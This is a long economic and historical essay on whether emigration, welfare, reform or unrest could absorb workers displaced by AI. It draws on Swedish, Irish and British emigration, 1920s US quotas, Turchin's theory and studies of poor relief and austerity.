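When European villages had no work for unskilled laborers, the Americas needed them, for example in the railways, mines and building sites of the United States. AI, by contrast, affects demand for the same jobs both in the countries workers would leave and in those they would move to. SIEPR cites evidence of weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in Britain as well as the United States. Chinese research described in *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) finds that applicants for exposed jobs have been sending more applications and getting fewer positive replies. According to *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), studies of Latin America also find that well-paid, educated office workers are the most exposed. A large study in Denmark, however, found no effect yet on employment, hours or earnings.

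Emigration works best when a slump is local. Italians who left after 2010 could go to countries that were recovering faster than Italy. If AI caused a slump in every rich country at once, displaced workers would have no obvious place to go.

Most workers whom AI has displaced so far in the United States also lack the wage incentive that drove the mass migration era. The cobbler who moved from Naples to San Francisco could almost triple his wage. An American analyst who loses her job would probably earn less almost anywhere else, because she already lives in one of the best-paid countries in the world. Someone displaced in Manila or Bogotá could still earn much more by moving to a rich country.

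Office workers would also find it harder to use their skills abroad than past emigrants did. A farm labourer from Calabria could dig a subway tunnel without knowing English or passing an exam. But lawyers are trained in one country's law, accountants often need a local licence, and nearly all office work requires fluent writing in the local language.

Entry rules are also far stricter. Before 1921 a healthy European needed little more than the fare to enter the United States. Most rich countries now require a job offer, and often a minimum salary or a degree. Congress caps new H-1B visas, the main American permit for skilled workers, at 85,000 a year for private companies, and most go to people in computer jobs. In July 2025 Britain limited most work visas to graduate-level jobs and stopped care homes from recruiting staff abroad. These rules favor occupations whose work AI can do most easily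 and keep people out of the ones with vacancies.

The economist Dean Baker, commenting on November's employment figures, described the United States as having "near-zero net immigration", according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026).

Remote work may help some people whose skills remain scarce, but it offers few opportunities to the people AI is displacing. A designer in Ohio can work for a firm in Zurich without a visa, but the firm can also hire someone in Lagos for less, and so can the designer's old employer. Jobs that people can do from home also tend to be the ones most exposed to AI, as a 2026 study by Lambert and Schindler found, because remote work and AI both depend on the work passing through a computer. Fairlie and Wu find some evidence that unemployment among new graduates in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work.

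### The outlets that remain

Manual jobs that must be done in person are the most plausible outlet for displaced workers, and building data centers has created many of them. Goldman estimates that construction employment connected to data centers has risen 319,000 above the normal trend since 2022, up from 212,000 in its June estimate. That is more than all the layoffs companies have attributed to AI. In November, specialist building contractors added 8,800 jobs while total American payrolls fell by 6,000. But the work ends when the buildings are finished, and an electrician's apprenticeship takes years.

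Care jobs are likely to last longer, because rich countries are aging and few people want a machine to bathe their parents. American health care added 17,000 jobs in November, but hospitals and other health companies also announced 7,345 job cuts that month, which Blumenfeld links to changes in Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. The number of carers a country employs depends on how much its government or families will pay, as well as on how many old people it has. Employers often report shortages in care because the pay is low, so a vacancy may not offer a tolerable wage.

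Some countries do let in foreigners for this kind of work. In 2024 Japan's government planned places for up to 820,000 foreign workers over five years in fields short of staff, including nursing care and construction. If 9% of the roughly 160 million jobs on American payrolls disappeared, more than 14 million people would be looking for work, and Japan's scheme would have room for about 6% of them. EU citizens have a much larger outlet because they can work in any member state without a visa. A displaced translator in Lisbon could train as a nurse in Munich, though she would need to learn German.

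An emigrant who did this would change occupation as well as country, as many emigrants did in 1900 when they left farms and started in the lowest-level jobs in American cities. The new occupation may have mattered as much as the new country, and displaced workers can still change occupation, often without leaving home.

Workers displaced by AI seem to be finding it difficult so far to move into other work. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that people who lose jobs to AI take about five weeks longer to find another, and that the new job tends to be exposed to AI as well. Workers aged 35 and over lose the most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers have stopped hiring beginners, so the two groups face different problems. A 23-year-old can still train as an electrician, while a 50-year-old paralegal with a mortgage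 has less time to earn back the cost of retraining.

### How many would have to leave

Taylor and Williamson's wage formula can be used to calculate how much emigration would offset a large fall in labor demand. Their middle estimate of how easily employers can substitute capital for workers is 0.62. If half of national income goes to labor, the elasticity of labor demand is 0.62 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 1.24 (economists write it as −1.24, because demand falls as wages rise).

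Suppose AI reduces the number of workers employers want at current wages by 20%, and everyone keeps looking for work. Wages would have to fall by about 16% (20% ÷ 1.24) before employers would hire them all. If contracts or minimum wages kept pay from falling, about a fifth of workers would be unemployed instead. Pay and the employment rate would both stay the same only if a fifth of the workforce left.

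Sweden lost about that share of its workforce, but over the forty years from 1870 to 1910. The table shows how many workers would have to leave each year to keep wages from falling, depending on how quickly AI reduced demand for labor.

| Fall in labor demand | Fall in wages if nobody leaves | Departures per 1,000 workers a year, over forty years | Departures per 1,000 workers a year, over ten years |
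|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 7% | 2.4 | 9.4 |
| 20% | 16% | 5.6 | 22 |
| 40% | 32% | 13 | 51 |

The 9% row uses Goldman's upper estimate of displaced workers. Many of them would find other jobs, so total labor demand would fall by less than 9%. Offsetting a full 9% fall within ten years would take almost twice the Swedish rate of emigration. Offsetting a 20% fall over the same period would take a rate two-thirds higher than Ireland's, which was about 13 per 1,000 on the same measure. In the United States, that would mean 32 million departures in a decade, compared with 41 million from eleven European countries over seventy years.

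Partial emigration would reduce the fall in wages in proportion to the number of workers who left. If 5% of workers left after a 20% fall in demand for labor, wages would fall by about 12% instead of 16%. The result also depends on labor's share of income, as it did for Ireland and Sweden. If labor's share were 60%, the elasticity would be 1.55 and wages would fall by about 13% with no emigration.

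All of this assumes that employers still need people and will pay more when fewer are available. That assumption fails if AI can do nearly everything a worker does. If software can do an hour's worth of bookkeeping for $8, no employer will pay a bookkeeper more than that for the same work, whether ten thousand bookkeepers are looking for jobs or a million. Emigration could still help those who left, if another country needed them, but it would not raise the pay of those who stayed.

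In the formula, this corresponds to very easy substitution. Raising the figure from 0.62 to 10 gives an elasticity of 20, so the departure of a fifth of all workers would raise wages by only 1%. The formula also implies that a 20% fall in demand would lower wages by only 1%, but this is misleading because the formula leaves out the price of AI. When that price sets the wage, pay falls as AI gets cheaper.

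Investment also affects wages differently. In Ireland, money from abroad could have softened the fall in wages by giving the extra workers tools and workshops. Companies worldwide are spending more than $1 trillion on AI in 2026, partly on equipment that can do people's work without them. That equipment raises wages only in jobs that AI can't do alone.

The effect of emigration depends mainly on how many such jobs remain. If AI automates most of a job but a person still has to do the rest, cheaper output may lead customers to buy so much more that employers need as many people as before. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has recently made this argument, although in May 2025 he predicted that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The illustration is a fair guide to what emigration could do if people's remaining share of the work is large,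 but no amount of emigration would protect wages if that share shrinks towards nothing.

### Would closing the door help the displaced?

A government could also try to reduce the labor surplus by admitting fewer foreigners. The United States did this with immigration quotas in the 1920s, and the evidence is discouraging. *Immigration Restrictions and Natives' Intergenerational Mobility* (Feigenbaum, Hung and colleagues, 2026) examines how the quotas affected American-born men who were children when the laws passed.

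They linked sons in the censuses of 1900, 1920 and 1940 to their fathers and checked whether each son had a higher-status occupation than his father. They then compared counties by how many immigrants the quotas had kept away. New immigrants tended to settle near earlier ones from the same country, so a county with many Italians in 1900 lost far more expected arrivals than one with equally many Germans. The comparison controls for each county's total number of foreigners in 1900, so it relies on differences in where they came from.

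White men did worse in counties more affected by the quotas. The differences below are for a county with 5 percentage points more exposure, roughly the gap between a lightly and a heavily affected place.

| Outcome for US-born white men | Change |
|---|---|
| Chance of a higher-status occupation than their father | −1.9 points (3.7%) |
| Weekly wage in 1940 | −2.6% |
| Hourly wage in 1940 | −2.3% |
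| Schooling | −0.16 years |

They were also less likely to have a job in 1940. Real wages for white men rose by roughly 10% to 20% between 1920 and 1940, so the loss in weekly pay equaled an eighth to a quarter of that rise.

Feigenbaum and colleagues think the main reason is that immigrants and American-born white men did different jobs that depended on each other. An employer who can't find labourers also needs fewer foremen. The loss of upward mobility was nearly twice as large where the missing immigrants came from non-English-speaking countries, whose workers were the least likely to compete for the same jobs. Canadians, Mexicans and Americans from other counties replaced some of the missing immigrants, but far from all. Less schooling accounts for at most 22% to 49% of the fall in weekly wages.

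The evidence is fairly strong. The quotas do not predict differences in mobility before 1920, and the results hold when Feigenbaum and colleagues measure exposure by the father's industry instead of by county, or control for how badly the Great Depression hit each place. The wage results are less secure because they come from a single census. Comparing counties also can't detect nationwide effects of the quotas, such as a general rise in pay for unskilled work.

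For Black men, by contrast, the estimates suggest that the quotas may have improved prospects slightly, though the effect could be due to chance. They competed with southern and eastern Europeans for urban jobs, so they stood to gain when employers could no longer hire the newcomers.

Workers displaced by AI could gain or lose from immigration restrictions. A marketing graduate who retrains as a carer or a roofer would compete directly with immigrants, so restricting immigration might raise her pay, as it may have done for Black men in the 1920s. Someone who keeps a job as a nurse manager or site engineer depends on carers and labourers, and would be more likely to lose. Displaced workers would also pay more for care and housing, since fewer people would be available to provide them.

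The United States already has slow job growth and hardly any immigration. Employers added an average of 47,000 jobs a month in the three months to November, which Baker says is enough to keep unemployment from rising when so few people are arriving. In November the unemployment rate fell to 4% even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, as 178,000 people left the labor force. Closing the border can therefore keep the unemployment rate low without giving displaced workers another place to work.

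## Would the lack of an outlet bring unrest, or leave workers too weak to protest?

If displaced workers can't easily emigrate, and closing the border doesn't create jobs for them, they will have to get help from governments and employers at home. Writers on AI and politics disagree about whether they could get it. Some expect discontent to grow until it turns violent. Others expect the prospect of violence to frighten governments into reform. The most pessimistic expect neither revolt nor reform, because people whose work nobody needs can't threaten anyone by striking or leaving.

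### Discontent that builds until it breaks out

The sociologist Jack Goldstone devised structural-demographic theory to explain early modern revolutions, and Peter Turchin has applied it to the modern United States. In this theory, a labor surplus holds down wages and enriches employers. More families then become rich or educated enough to expect power and status, but the number of senior posts hardly grows. Goldstone and Turchin call this elite overproduction. Some of the disappointed candidates turn against the government and organize discontented poorer people, while the state runs short of money to respond.

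According to Davis and Feeney's *Explaining British Political Stability After 1832* (2017), Goldstone measured this pressure in nineteenth-century countries by multiplying an index of popular hardship, built from food prices and real wages, by an index of elite competition, built from enrollment in universities and elite schools. Doubling one index therefore doubles the pressure, while doubling both quadruples it. Hardship without ambitious leaders, or leaders without hardship, should produce much less trouble than the two together. Turchin told UnHerd that earlier American radicals who turned to bombs and killings got nowhere because workers at the time were doing well.

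AI could push up both indexes. Turchin, in *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, argues that earlier machines mostly hurt workers without degrees, who had few means of organizing, while AI threatens people with advanced degrees. He worries most about lawyers, because Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained in law. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. In 2020, about a quarter of new law graduates started near $190,000 and about half near $60,000, with almost none in between. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work. He writes that such a surplus usually ends in "a revolution or a civil war, or both", and expects a destabilizing shock lasting perhaps a decade.

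The historical basis for that forecast is a database of about a hundred crises. In *How to Avoid a Civil War, by the Man Who Predicted Trump*, a Guardian interview reprinted by The Conclave, Turchin reports that 75% of them ended in revolution, civil war or both. But the database can't show how often a surplus of graduates leads to a crisis, because it would leave out countries that had a surplus and stayed calm. In *How Do Societies End “End Times”?*, Turchin (2025) adds that countries get out of crises in many ways, some without bloodshed.

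### How Britain avoided revolution

Britain in the 1830s and 1840s is the best-known example of a country that came through such a crisis without a revolution, and some accounts partly credit emigration. England's population grew by 92% between 1800 and 1850, compared with 31% in France. Yet France had revolutions in 1830 and 1848, while Britain had none, even though Chartism drew about three million supporters at its height. Goldstone attributes this to British industry creating enough jobs and to Parliament defusing the crisis of 1830–32 by widening the vote.

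Davis and Feeney think that jobs and reform were not enough to keep Britain stable, and that emigration and the empire also helped. Poor people could go to North America or Australia. Public money helped pay the fares of almost 750,000 emigrants to Australia and New Zealand, about half of all who went there. The empire also gave ambitious people posts as officials and officers. After 1815, up to three-quarters of the infantry in an army of more than 100,000 served overseas. France cut its military spending, and its officers' pay stagnated until they earned about half as much as British officers, which caused resentment that fed later uprisings.

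To measure unrest, Davis and Feeney searched the archive of *The Times* for political violence in which someone died, and read roughly 4% of the nearly 50,000 results. The table gives their estimates of deadly incidents per year.

| Decade | Britain | Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| 1820s | 2.2 | 7.8 |
| 1830s | 11.5 | 33.6 |
| 1840s | 0 | 24.9 |
| 1850s | 0 | 8.9 |
| 1860s | 1.3 | 10.5 |
| 1870s | 0 | 3.8 |
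| 1880s | 0 | 18.2 |
| 1890s | 0 | 0 |

Each relevant report in the sample stands for about 22 in the full results, or roughly ten separate incidents, so a decade with an estimate of zero could still have had about one incident a year. A full reading of the results for 1831 supports the estimates: it found 10 deadly incidents in Britain and 34 in Ireland, close to the estimated yearly averages for that decade.

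The fall in violence in Britain after the 1830s is too steep to be a sampling accident, but emigration is only one possible reason. Departures from the United Kingdom rose from 12,510 in 1816 to 176,554 in 1856, and much of that increase came after the violence had already fallen. Many of the later emigrants were Irish and escaping the Famine, so their departure did little to relieve Manchester. Ireland lost about 142 people per thousand to emigration in the 1880s, twice the rate for the British Isles as a whole, and still had about 18 deadly incidents a year. Irish violence did fall after the Famine, when the route to America opened up, but the Famine had also cut the population by a quarter. Davis and Feeney admit that nobody can prove what would have happened without emigration.

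*Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025), a later paper co-written by Turchin, Davis and Feeney, gives emigration a smaller role. It says that emigration's effect on English stability "should not be overstated", citing Ireland, and rates reform as more important. Reform can't be the whole explanation either. The Reform Act of 1832 left most working men without the vote, which is one reason Chartism arose, and Parliament then rejected the Chartists' petitions. But the Act gave many middle-class men the vote, and in 1848 most of them sided with the government. That fits the part of Turchin's theory in which discontented workers need allies of higher rank.

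### Are there too many graduates?

Turchin's forecast for the United States therefore depends heavily on graduates. The political scientist Yascha Mounk rejects this part of it in *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, objecting that Turchin defines "elite" by income in some periods and by high office in others. If the word means anyone with a degree, American graduates are doing well, with a median household income of $117,600 against $80,610 for all households, and about 5% unemployment among those aged 22 to 27. If it means people who hope for rare positions, such as would-be professors and poets, there have always been too many.

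The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from figures on underemployment, meaning graduates working in jobs that don't require a degree. Small Wars Journal (2025), which applies Turchin's argument to AI, gives a rate above 50% even ten years after graduation. Mounk gives 52% one year after graduation, and cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York research finding that graduates are no more underemployed than three decades ago. A rate that has hardly changed in thirty years can't explain why American politics became less stable.

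Mounk grants that frustrated graduates can be dangerous. He cites the political scientist Samuel Huntington's example of South Korea, where law schools in 1960 produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb. Students helped bring down the government that year. But Mounk argues that a disappointed American novelist can become an advertising executive or a university administrator and earn well above the median wage, while a South Korean law graduate might have ended up in a factory.

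That reply is convincing about the past, but it assumes a large supply of ordinary office jobs, which are the most exposed to AI. If those jobs became scarce, the American novelist would be closer to the South Korean lawyer. Fortune (2026) reports that law schools have record enrollment just as firms may be about to hire fewer beginners. Jen Leonard, founder of the consultancy Creative Lawyers, warns in the same article that entry-level jobs lost in a recession might not come back this time. Most graduates are still employed, so the surplus is a forecast for now.

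In a discussion below his essay, Turchin agrees with a reader that one condition for revolt is weakening, because the number of Americans in the most rebellious age group has been falling since the late 2010s. He doesn't think age is the main cause of instability, though. Another reader asks what, other than founding colonies to employ them, could keep a surplus elite from causing trouble. Turchin suggests less competitive lives, state-created jobs, a fairer division of income and, apparently half-jokingly, colonizing the Solar System.

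Some researchers also expect violence from people outside the elite. Wilkins's *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis, Will the Public Explode* reports on a recent paper by Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, who argues that AI creates conditions that have historically preceded political violence. As executives hire more guards, he expects attackers to move to easier targets, such as researchers on open campuses, power substations and local politicians who approved a data center.

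This argument is more useful for predicting who is at risk than how much violence there will be. The grievances Wilkins draws from it are data centers that towns never agreed to, corporate surveillance and public money for technology companies, none of which depends on job losses. A list of conditions also doesn't show how often they lead to violence, since many places have had the same conditions and stayed peaceful. A few angry people can attack a substation, so such attacks could become more common without a wider revolt, and would tell us little about what unemployed people in general were likely to do.

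### Fear of revolt as a reason for reform

Rulers can also make concessions before unrest breaks out. Karadja and Prawitz explained Sweden's reforms by drawing on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory, in which a ruling group threatened with revolt can use force, hand over money or share power. In a simple version of the model, the majority gains from revolt if the rich receive a larger share of national income than a revolt would destroy.

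Suppose national income is 100, of which the rich receive 40 and everyone else 60. A revolt would destroy 30 and leave 70 for the rebels to share, so they would gain 10. The rich could remove the temptation by handing over 10 a year. But people can organize a revolt only occasionally, perhaps in one year out of ten, and once the danger passes, the rich would benefit from stopping the payments. The majority knows this, so it doesn't trust the offer. Giving the majority the vote solves the problem, because it can then keep taxing the rich in quiet years.

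If AI raised the owners' share of income from 40 to 60, the majority would receive 40 and a revolt would gain them 30 instead of 10. The theory then predicts larger concessions, as long as people can still organize and rulers would still fare worse by using force than by giving way. It also implies that if the danger of revolt were permanent, the rich would keep paying out of fear, and the majority would have less need for new rights to guarantee the payments. Lasting mass unemployment might therefore bring cash benefits without a greater say in government.

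*Crises Averted* describes how rulers gave way to protest in the early Roman Republic. Ordinary citizens, the plebs, fell into debt while they were away fighting, and creditors could force some of them into bondage. Over about two centuries of protest, the ruling families abolished debt bondage, distributed land and gave the plebs their own officials, and in 287 BCE they made the decisions of the plebs' assembly binding. Hoyer and colleagues point out that Rome was at war in almost every decade and that its rulers needed the plebs as soldiers and farmers. Sweden's landowners also needed farm workers, and its government needed conscripts, when they debated reform in the 1900s.

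Fear doesn't always lead to reform. Many Italian landowners and conservative voters who feared socialism after the First World War backed the Fascists instead. The prediction's weakest assumption is that frightened elites will prefer concessions to force. AI could make force easier to use, since surveillance software and armed drones reduce the need for soldiers and police, who might refuse to fire on their neighbours.

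### Growth without jobs

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay in his newsletter Free Systems, the political scientist Andrew Hall asks how democratic politics might respond to AI if output grew quickly while jobs disappeared. He argues that the New Deal was possible partly because the Depression had hurt financiers as well as farmers and the unemployed. If AI made its owners richer while other people lost their jobs, voters would be angry at being shut out of a boom, and the rich would have more to spend on resisting them. The closest precedent he finds is the Industrial Revolution, when political adjustment took most of a century, by way of Chartism, socialist parties and several near-revolutions.

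Hall distinguishes anxiety from backlash, which he defines as concrete demands for punitive policies. He predicts that a backlash will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people clearly blame AI. He calls the number arbitrary but supports it with recent estimates suggesting that each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point. By those estimates, a two-point rise would have been enough to reverse the 2024 election. He also expects anger to spread well beyond the unemployed, because research on voting finds that people judge the economy partly by how their neighbours and others like them are doing.

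The unemployment rate may be a poor trigger, however, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect it to reach only 6% by 2030 even if AI advances quickly, up from 4% in November 2026. But they expect many more people to leave the labor force over the longer run, so AI could put millions out of work without ever activating Hall's trigger. The evidence linking unemployment to votes also comes from recessions, when output and jobs fell together, and Hall accepts that the link may not hold in a boom.

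Hall doubts that companies or governments can settle the matter in advance. In his reading of American history, the people affected have won major social reforms through conflict. Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from sit-down strikes and from rivals who promised voters far more. Hall cites Acemoglu and Robinson's view that lasting institutions come from bargaining between groups that each have real power. If displaced workers lack that power, companies and governments don't have to bargain with them.

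### When nobody needs the workers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI to remove that power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests reliably only because they needed people to take part. Once machines do the work better, they expect competition to reward replacing people instead of looking after them, and anyone who resists to lose out to those who don't. The effects can spread from one area to another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier.

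Strikers could lose their power if AI lets owners keep producing without them. Suppose a factory produces goods worth 1,000 a day after materials and pays 600 in wages, leaving a profit of 400. A strike stops production and costs the owner 400 a day. Now suppose the owner could use AI to keep part of the factory running, at a cost of 200 a day.

| Output AI could keep going during a strike | Owner's profit on a strike day | Cost of the strike to the owner |
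|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 400 |
| 40% | 200 | 200 |
| 60% | 400 | 0 |

At 60%, the strike no longer hurts the owner, though AI is still far from doing all the work. The workers could lose their bargaining power before they lost their jobs, simply because the owner could replace them. The first signs might be smaller pay rises and fewer strikes, which a government could easily mistake for contentment.

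The threat to leave would also lose force. Turgot expected emigration to make governments behave better because they would not want to lose their people, but a government that needs few workers and soldiers loses little when people leave, and might even welcome the savings on their benefits.

Turchin uses horses as the extreme case of workers too weak to protest. The number of horses in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960 as engines replaced them, and society hardly noticed, because horses have no social power. He doesn't think replacing people would cause as little disruption. Of the groups he discusses, educated people have the skills and connections to organize, and he expects AI to hit them hard.

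Workers could be too weak to protest even if most kept their jobs. In *AI taking your job isn't the only problem, it's dividing workers too*, Balcazar doubts that AI can replace most labor but thinks a united protest is unlikely because AI helps some workers while it undermines others. A programmer whose pay has risen has little reason to strike alongside a data-entry clerk who has been laid off. Balcazar expects political power to concentrate further among top earners, who can then block redistribution.

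### Votes, customers and taxes

People have other sources of power besides their labor, most obviously the vote. Retired people can't strike, but politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. If displaced workers voted as reliably as pensioners do, they could win a good deal of support even if no one needed their labor. The comparison isn't exact, because most voters expect to grow old, while many may not expect to lose their jobs to AI. Voters would also rely on news and entertainment that AI companies might increasingly control, which Kulveit and colleagues see as one way voting could lose its power.

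Companies also need customers, and if millions of people lost their wages, sales of cars, meals and holidays would fall. Businesses would therefore share an interest in keeping people's incomes up. But no single company can protect its own sales by keeping staff it doesn't need, because its workers spend most of their pay elsewhere. Companies could also sell more to the rich, to governments and to one another. A boycott works only if those taking part have money to spend, so people's power as consumers mostly depends on having an income.

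Governments in rich countries raise much of their revenue from wages, so mass job losses would cut their income while raising the cost of benefits. That gives them a strong reason to keep people in work or to find another source of revenue. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state living mainly on taxes from AI profits would depend more on AI companies than on its citizens, much as some autocrats depend on oil. Norway stayed democratic after it became rich from oil, which suggests that such dependence need not end badly, but it was already a stable democracy when the money arrived.

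The transition years could be the most dangerous. Revenue from wage taxes might shrink before governments learn to tax AI, and a state short of money is one of the conditions for upheaval in Turchin's theory. Davis and Feeney note that the British state could still afford large armies and high spending during the Chartist protests.

### What the emigration record favors

Each prediction finds some support in the history of emigration, and each has cases against it.

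| Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Unrest breaks out | Developing countries with more emigration had fewer small armed conflicts; threshing machines led to fewer riots near manufacturing towns | Ireland's Land War and Italy's strikes of 1920 happened while people could leave |
| Fear forces reform | Sweden's elites conceded land, votes and an eight-hour day to a movement they feared | Italy's elites answered a similar threat by backing the Fascists |
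| Workers lose their power | Swedish unions were stronger where more people had left; Irish farm unions weakened when jobs became scarce in 1921 | English labourers rioted in 1830 although farmers could replace them |

The Swedish result bears most directly on the last prediction. If Karadja and Prawitz are right, unions there depended on workers' option to leave and on employers' need for them, and AI could take away both. A Swedish worker might have had a brother in Chicago who could house him and recommend him for a job. A displaced bookkeeper has no equivalent, and her employer doesn't need bookkeepers. If the Swedish relationship also holds in reverse, we should expect fewer union members and strikers, and perhaps fewer votes for the left.

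That inference could fail, because Sweden's records cover organized protest but not riots. The labourers of 1830 had almost no bargaining power, and that may be one reason they burned barns instead of going on strike. Losing bargaining power makes strikes less likely to succeed, but it doesn't make people less angry. The most likely result may be less organized protest and more scattered violence. That could be worse for a government than a strong union movement, because nobody could negotiate for the people involved or call them off.

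The studies of developing countries and English parishes also compare places with more and fewer outlets for workers, and they suggest that closing an outlet would add to violence. But both estimates are imprecise, and the poor young men studied had little in common with displaced graduates. Neither result conflicts with the Swedish one, since a lack of outlets can both weaken unions and make riots more likely.

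### Signs in 2026

AI has already made Americans anxious about work. Wilkins reports a survey in which seven in ten said it would make jobs harder to find, and another in which a surprising number of workers admitted to sabotaging their company's AI. Sabotage suits people who can't bargain openly, such as the Nottingham knitters who removed parts from stocking frames. But staff may also undermine new software because they resent it, so the admissions aren't a good measure of how many fear for their jobs.

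Violence over AI has been rare and, so far, committed by individuals. A 20-year-old firebombed the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. One attack shows that hostility to AI can turn violent, but not that people are rebelling over lost work. Altman, who said in 2023 that jobs were "definitely going away, full stop", now says that such pessimism is probably wrong in the long run.

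In the spring of 2026, few Americans treated AI as a political priority. Hall cites an April Fox News poll in which no more than 1% named it as the country's most important issue. He and his coding agents also collected three years of state AI bills and found that those on labor were modest. Democrats mostly wanted limits on surveillance and automated firing, while Republicans mostly wanted data and workforce planning. Data centers provoked stronger feelings, and Graham Platner, a Senate candidate in Maine, promised to support "anything" that would slow them down. Hall thinks much of that opposition comes from people who don't want large buildings near their homes.

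AI had become a more prominent issue by the midterm elections in November. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale (2026), describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills they blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. Democrats won both houses of Congress. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, from the news site Transformer (2026), concludes that AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures, but that campaign groups favoring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly.

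Candidates were therefore campaigning on AI job losses when unemployment was near 4% and employers were still blaming few layoffs on AI. Hall expected no backlash until job losses were much larger. He may still be right about punitive laws, since Transformer expects tougher AI legislation but notes that it would need President Trump's signature. This early attention is some evidence that politicians respond to trouble before it arrives. But most of the voters they were responding to still had jobs, and protecting people from chatbots costs far less than replacing their wages.

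## What could governments put in emigration's place?

Emigration helped surplus workers in three ways. Emigrants earned more, and many sent money home. Workers who stayed faced less competition for jobs, which probably raised Irish wages by 10% to 20%. And anyone who could leave had less to fear from a bad employer, even if they never left. Emigration cost governments very little, because emigrants and their relatives bought most of the tickets. A replacement will cost taxpayers or shareholders far more, and most of the options provide only some of these benefits.

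| Substitute | Income | Scarcer labor | Alternative to a bad employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits | Yes, for some months | No | Partly, if dismissed workers can claim |
| Basic income or dividends | Yes | Hardly | Partly |
| Shorter working week | No | Yes, if employers still need people | Slightly |
| Earlier retirement | For older workers | In senior jobs | No |
| Slower adoption of AI | Existing wages continue | Yes, for a while | Slightly |
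| Public jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relocation and retraining | Once a new job starts | In the place or trade people leave | Yes, if someone is hiring |

### Income support and riots

In a book published in 1683, the English judge Matthew Hale warned that where many people are very poor, "the Rich cannot long or safely continue to be wealthy". England already had a system for preventing this. Under the Old Poor Law, which lasted from 1601 to 1834, every parish had to tax property to support its destitute, who had a legal right to help. By 1803 relief equaled almost a third of the income of the poorest 30% of households.

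Greif and Iyigun (2013), in *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?*, compared relief spending in 39 counties at six dates between 1685 and 1815 with the number of food riots in the years after each date. One standard deviation more relief per person was associated with about half as many riots. Relief mostly affected whether a county had any riots at all, and made little difference to the number in counties that had any.

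The estimate is less certain than it sounds, because it loses statistical significance once Greif and Iyigun allow for nationwide changes over time, and recovers it only if they leave out the 1815 relief figures. After 1815, counties with more relief had more riots, perhaps because relief had begun to encourage population growth. Counties with more relief also had more protests over land and enclosure, possibly because enclosure made people both poorer and angrier. But officials tended to spend more when harvests failed and riots were likely, which would hide part of any calming effect. Relief probably reduced food riots in the eighteenth century, but it is unclear by how much.

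If poor relief reduced disorder, employers benefited too. Greif and Iyigun (2013), in *Social Organizations, Violence, and Modern Growth*, find that disorder held back innovation, so relief may have made it easier to introduce machines that put people out of work.

Parliament cut relief sharply in 1834 and required the poor to enter workhouses, where it wanted conditions to be worse than those of the lowest-paid labourer. People protested against the workhouses in many places, but the effect on theft is better measured. Melander and Miotto (2023), in *Welfare Cuts and Crime*, used more than 250,000 criminal charges to compare counties that had spent a lot on relief before the reform with counties that had spent little. They estimate that the cuts led to about 2,700 extra non-violent property crimes a year, a rise of 17%. The effect was strongest in winter, when farm labourers had least work.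 Parliament had acted partly because economists blamed relief for idleness and large families, but Clark and Page, in *Welfare reform, 1834*, find no evidence of the social costs that critics of relief alleged.

Officials could also send a claimant living outside his home parish back there. English relief therefore gave people an income but discouraged them from looking for work elsewhere. A modern benefit need not discourage them.

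The broadest evidence comes from *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth's study of 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. It counts the riots, anti-government demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions reported in the *New York Times*. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 such events in years when government spending rose, 2.7 in years with cuts of more than 3% of national income, and about 4 in years with cuts of 5% or more.

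A recession could cause both the cuts and the unrest, so Ponticelli and Voth controlled for economic growth. With that control, a cut larger by 2.5% of national income was associated with 0.16 more events per 10 million people, against an average of 0.72. They also used neighbouring countries' earlier spending decisions, which governments tend to copy, as an instrumental variable. This raised the estimate to 1.7, about ten times as large. Ponticelli and Voth suggest that politicians avoid cuts when people are already restless, which would make the simpler estimate too small. But the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, because the instrument is only moderately strong and the two estimates are so far apart.

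Tax rises had no detectable link with unrest. If AI displacement shrank a government's income tax receipts, the government could raise other taxes or cut spending, and this evidence suggests that cutting spending would be more dangerous.

These studies mostly examine cuts to government support, and people may resent losing a benefit more than they appreciate gaining one. Some of the harm from cuts also doesn't take the form of protest. Giulietti and McConnell (2024) find that crime rose in the parts of England and Wales most exposed to the 2012 benefit cuts. Violent crime accounted for the rise, and worsening mental health and alcohol misuse seem to explain part of it.

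### Making workers scarcer

Suppose AI reduces the hours of work employers want at current wages by 20%. Cutting the working week from 40 hours to 32 would let everyone keep their job, but if hourly pay stayed the same, everyone's weekly pay would fall by a fifth. This would spread the lost pay across all workers without reducing the total. If a fifth of workers had emigrated instead, the rest would have kept their jobs and their full pay.

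Advocates of a four-day week usually want weekly pay to stay the same, which would raise the cost of each hour to employers by 25%. With an elasticity of labor demand of 1.24, the illustrative figure based on Taylor and Williamson's work, employers would want about 24% fewer hours. Because each person would work only 20% fewer hours, the number of jobs would fall by about 5%. Fewer jobs would be lost if people got more done per hour, or if AI made each worker productive enough for employers to afford the extra cost.

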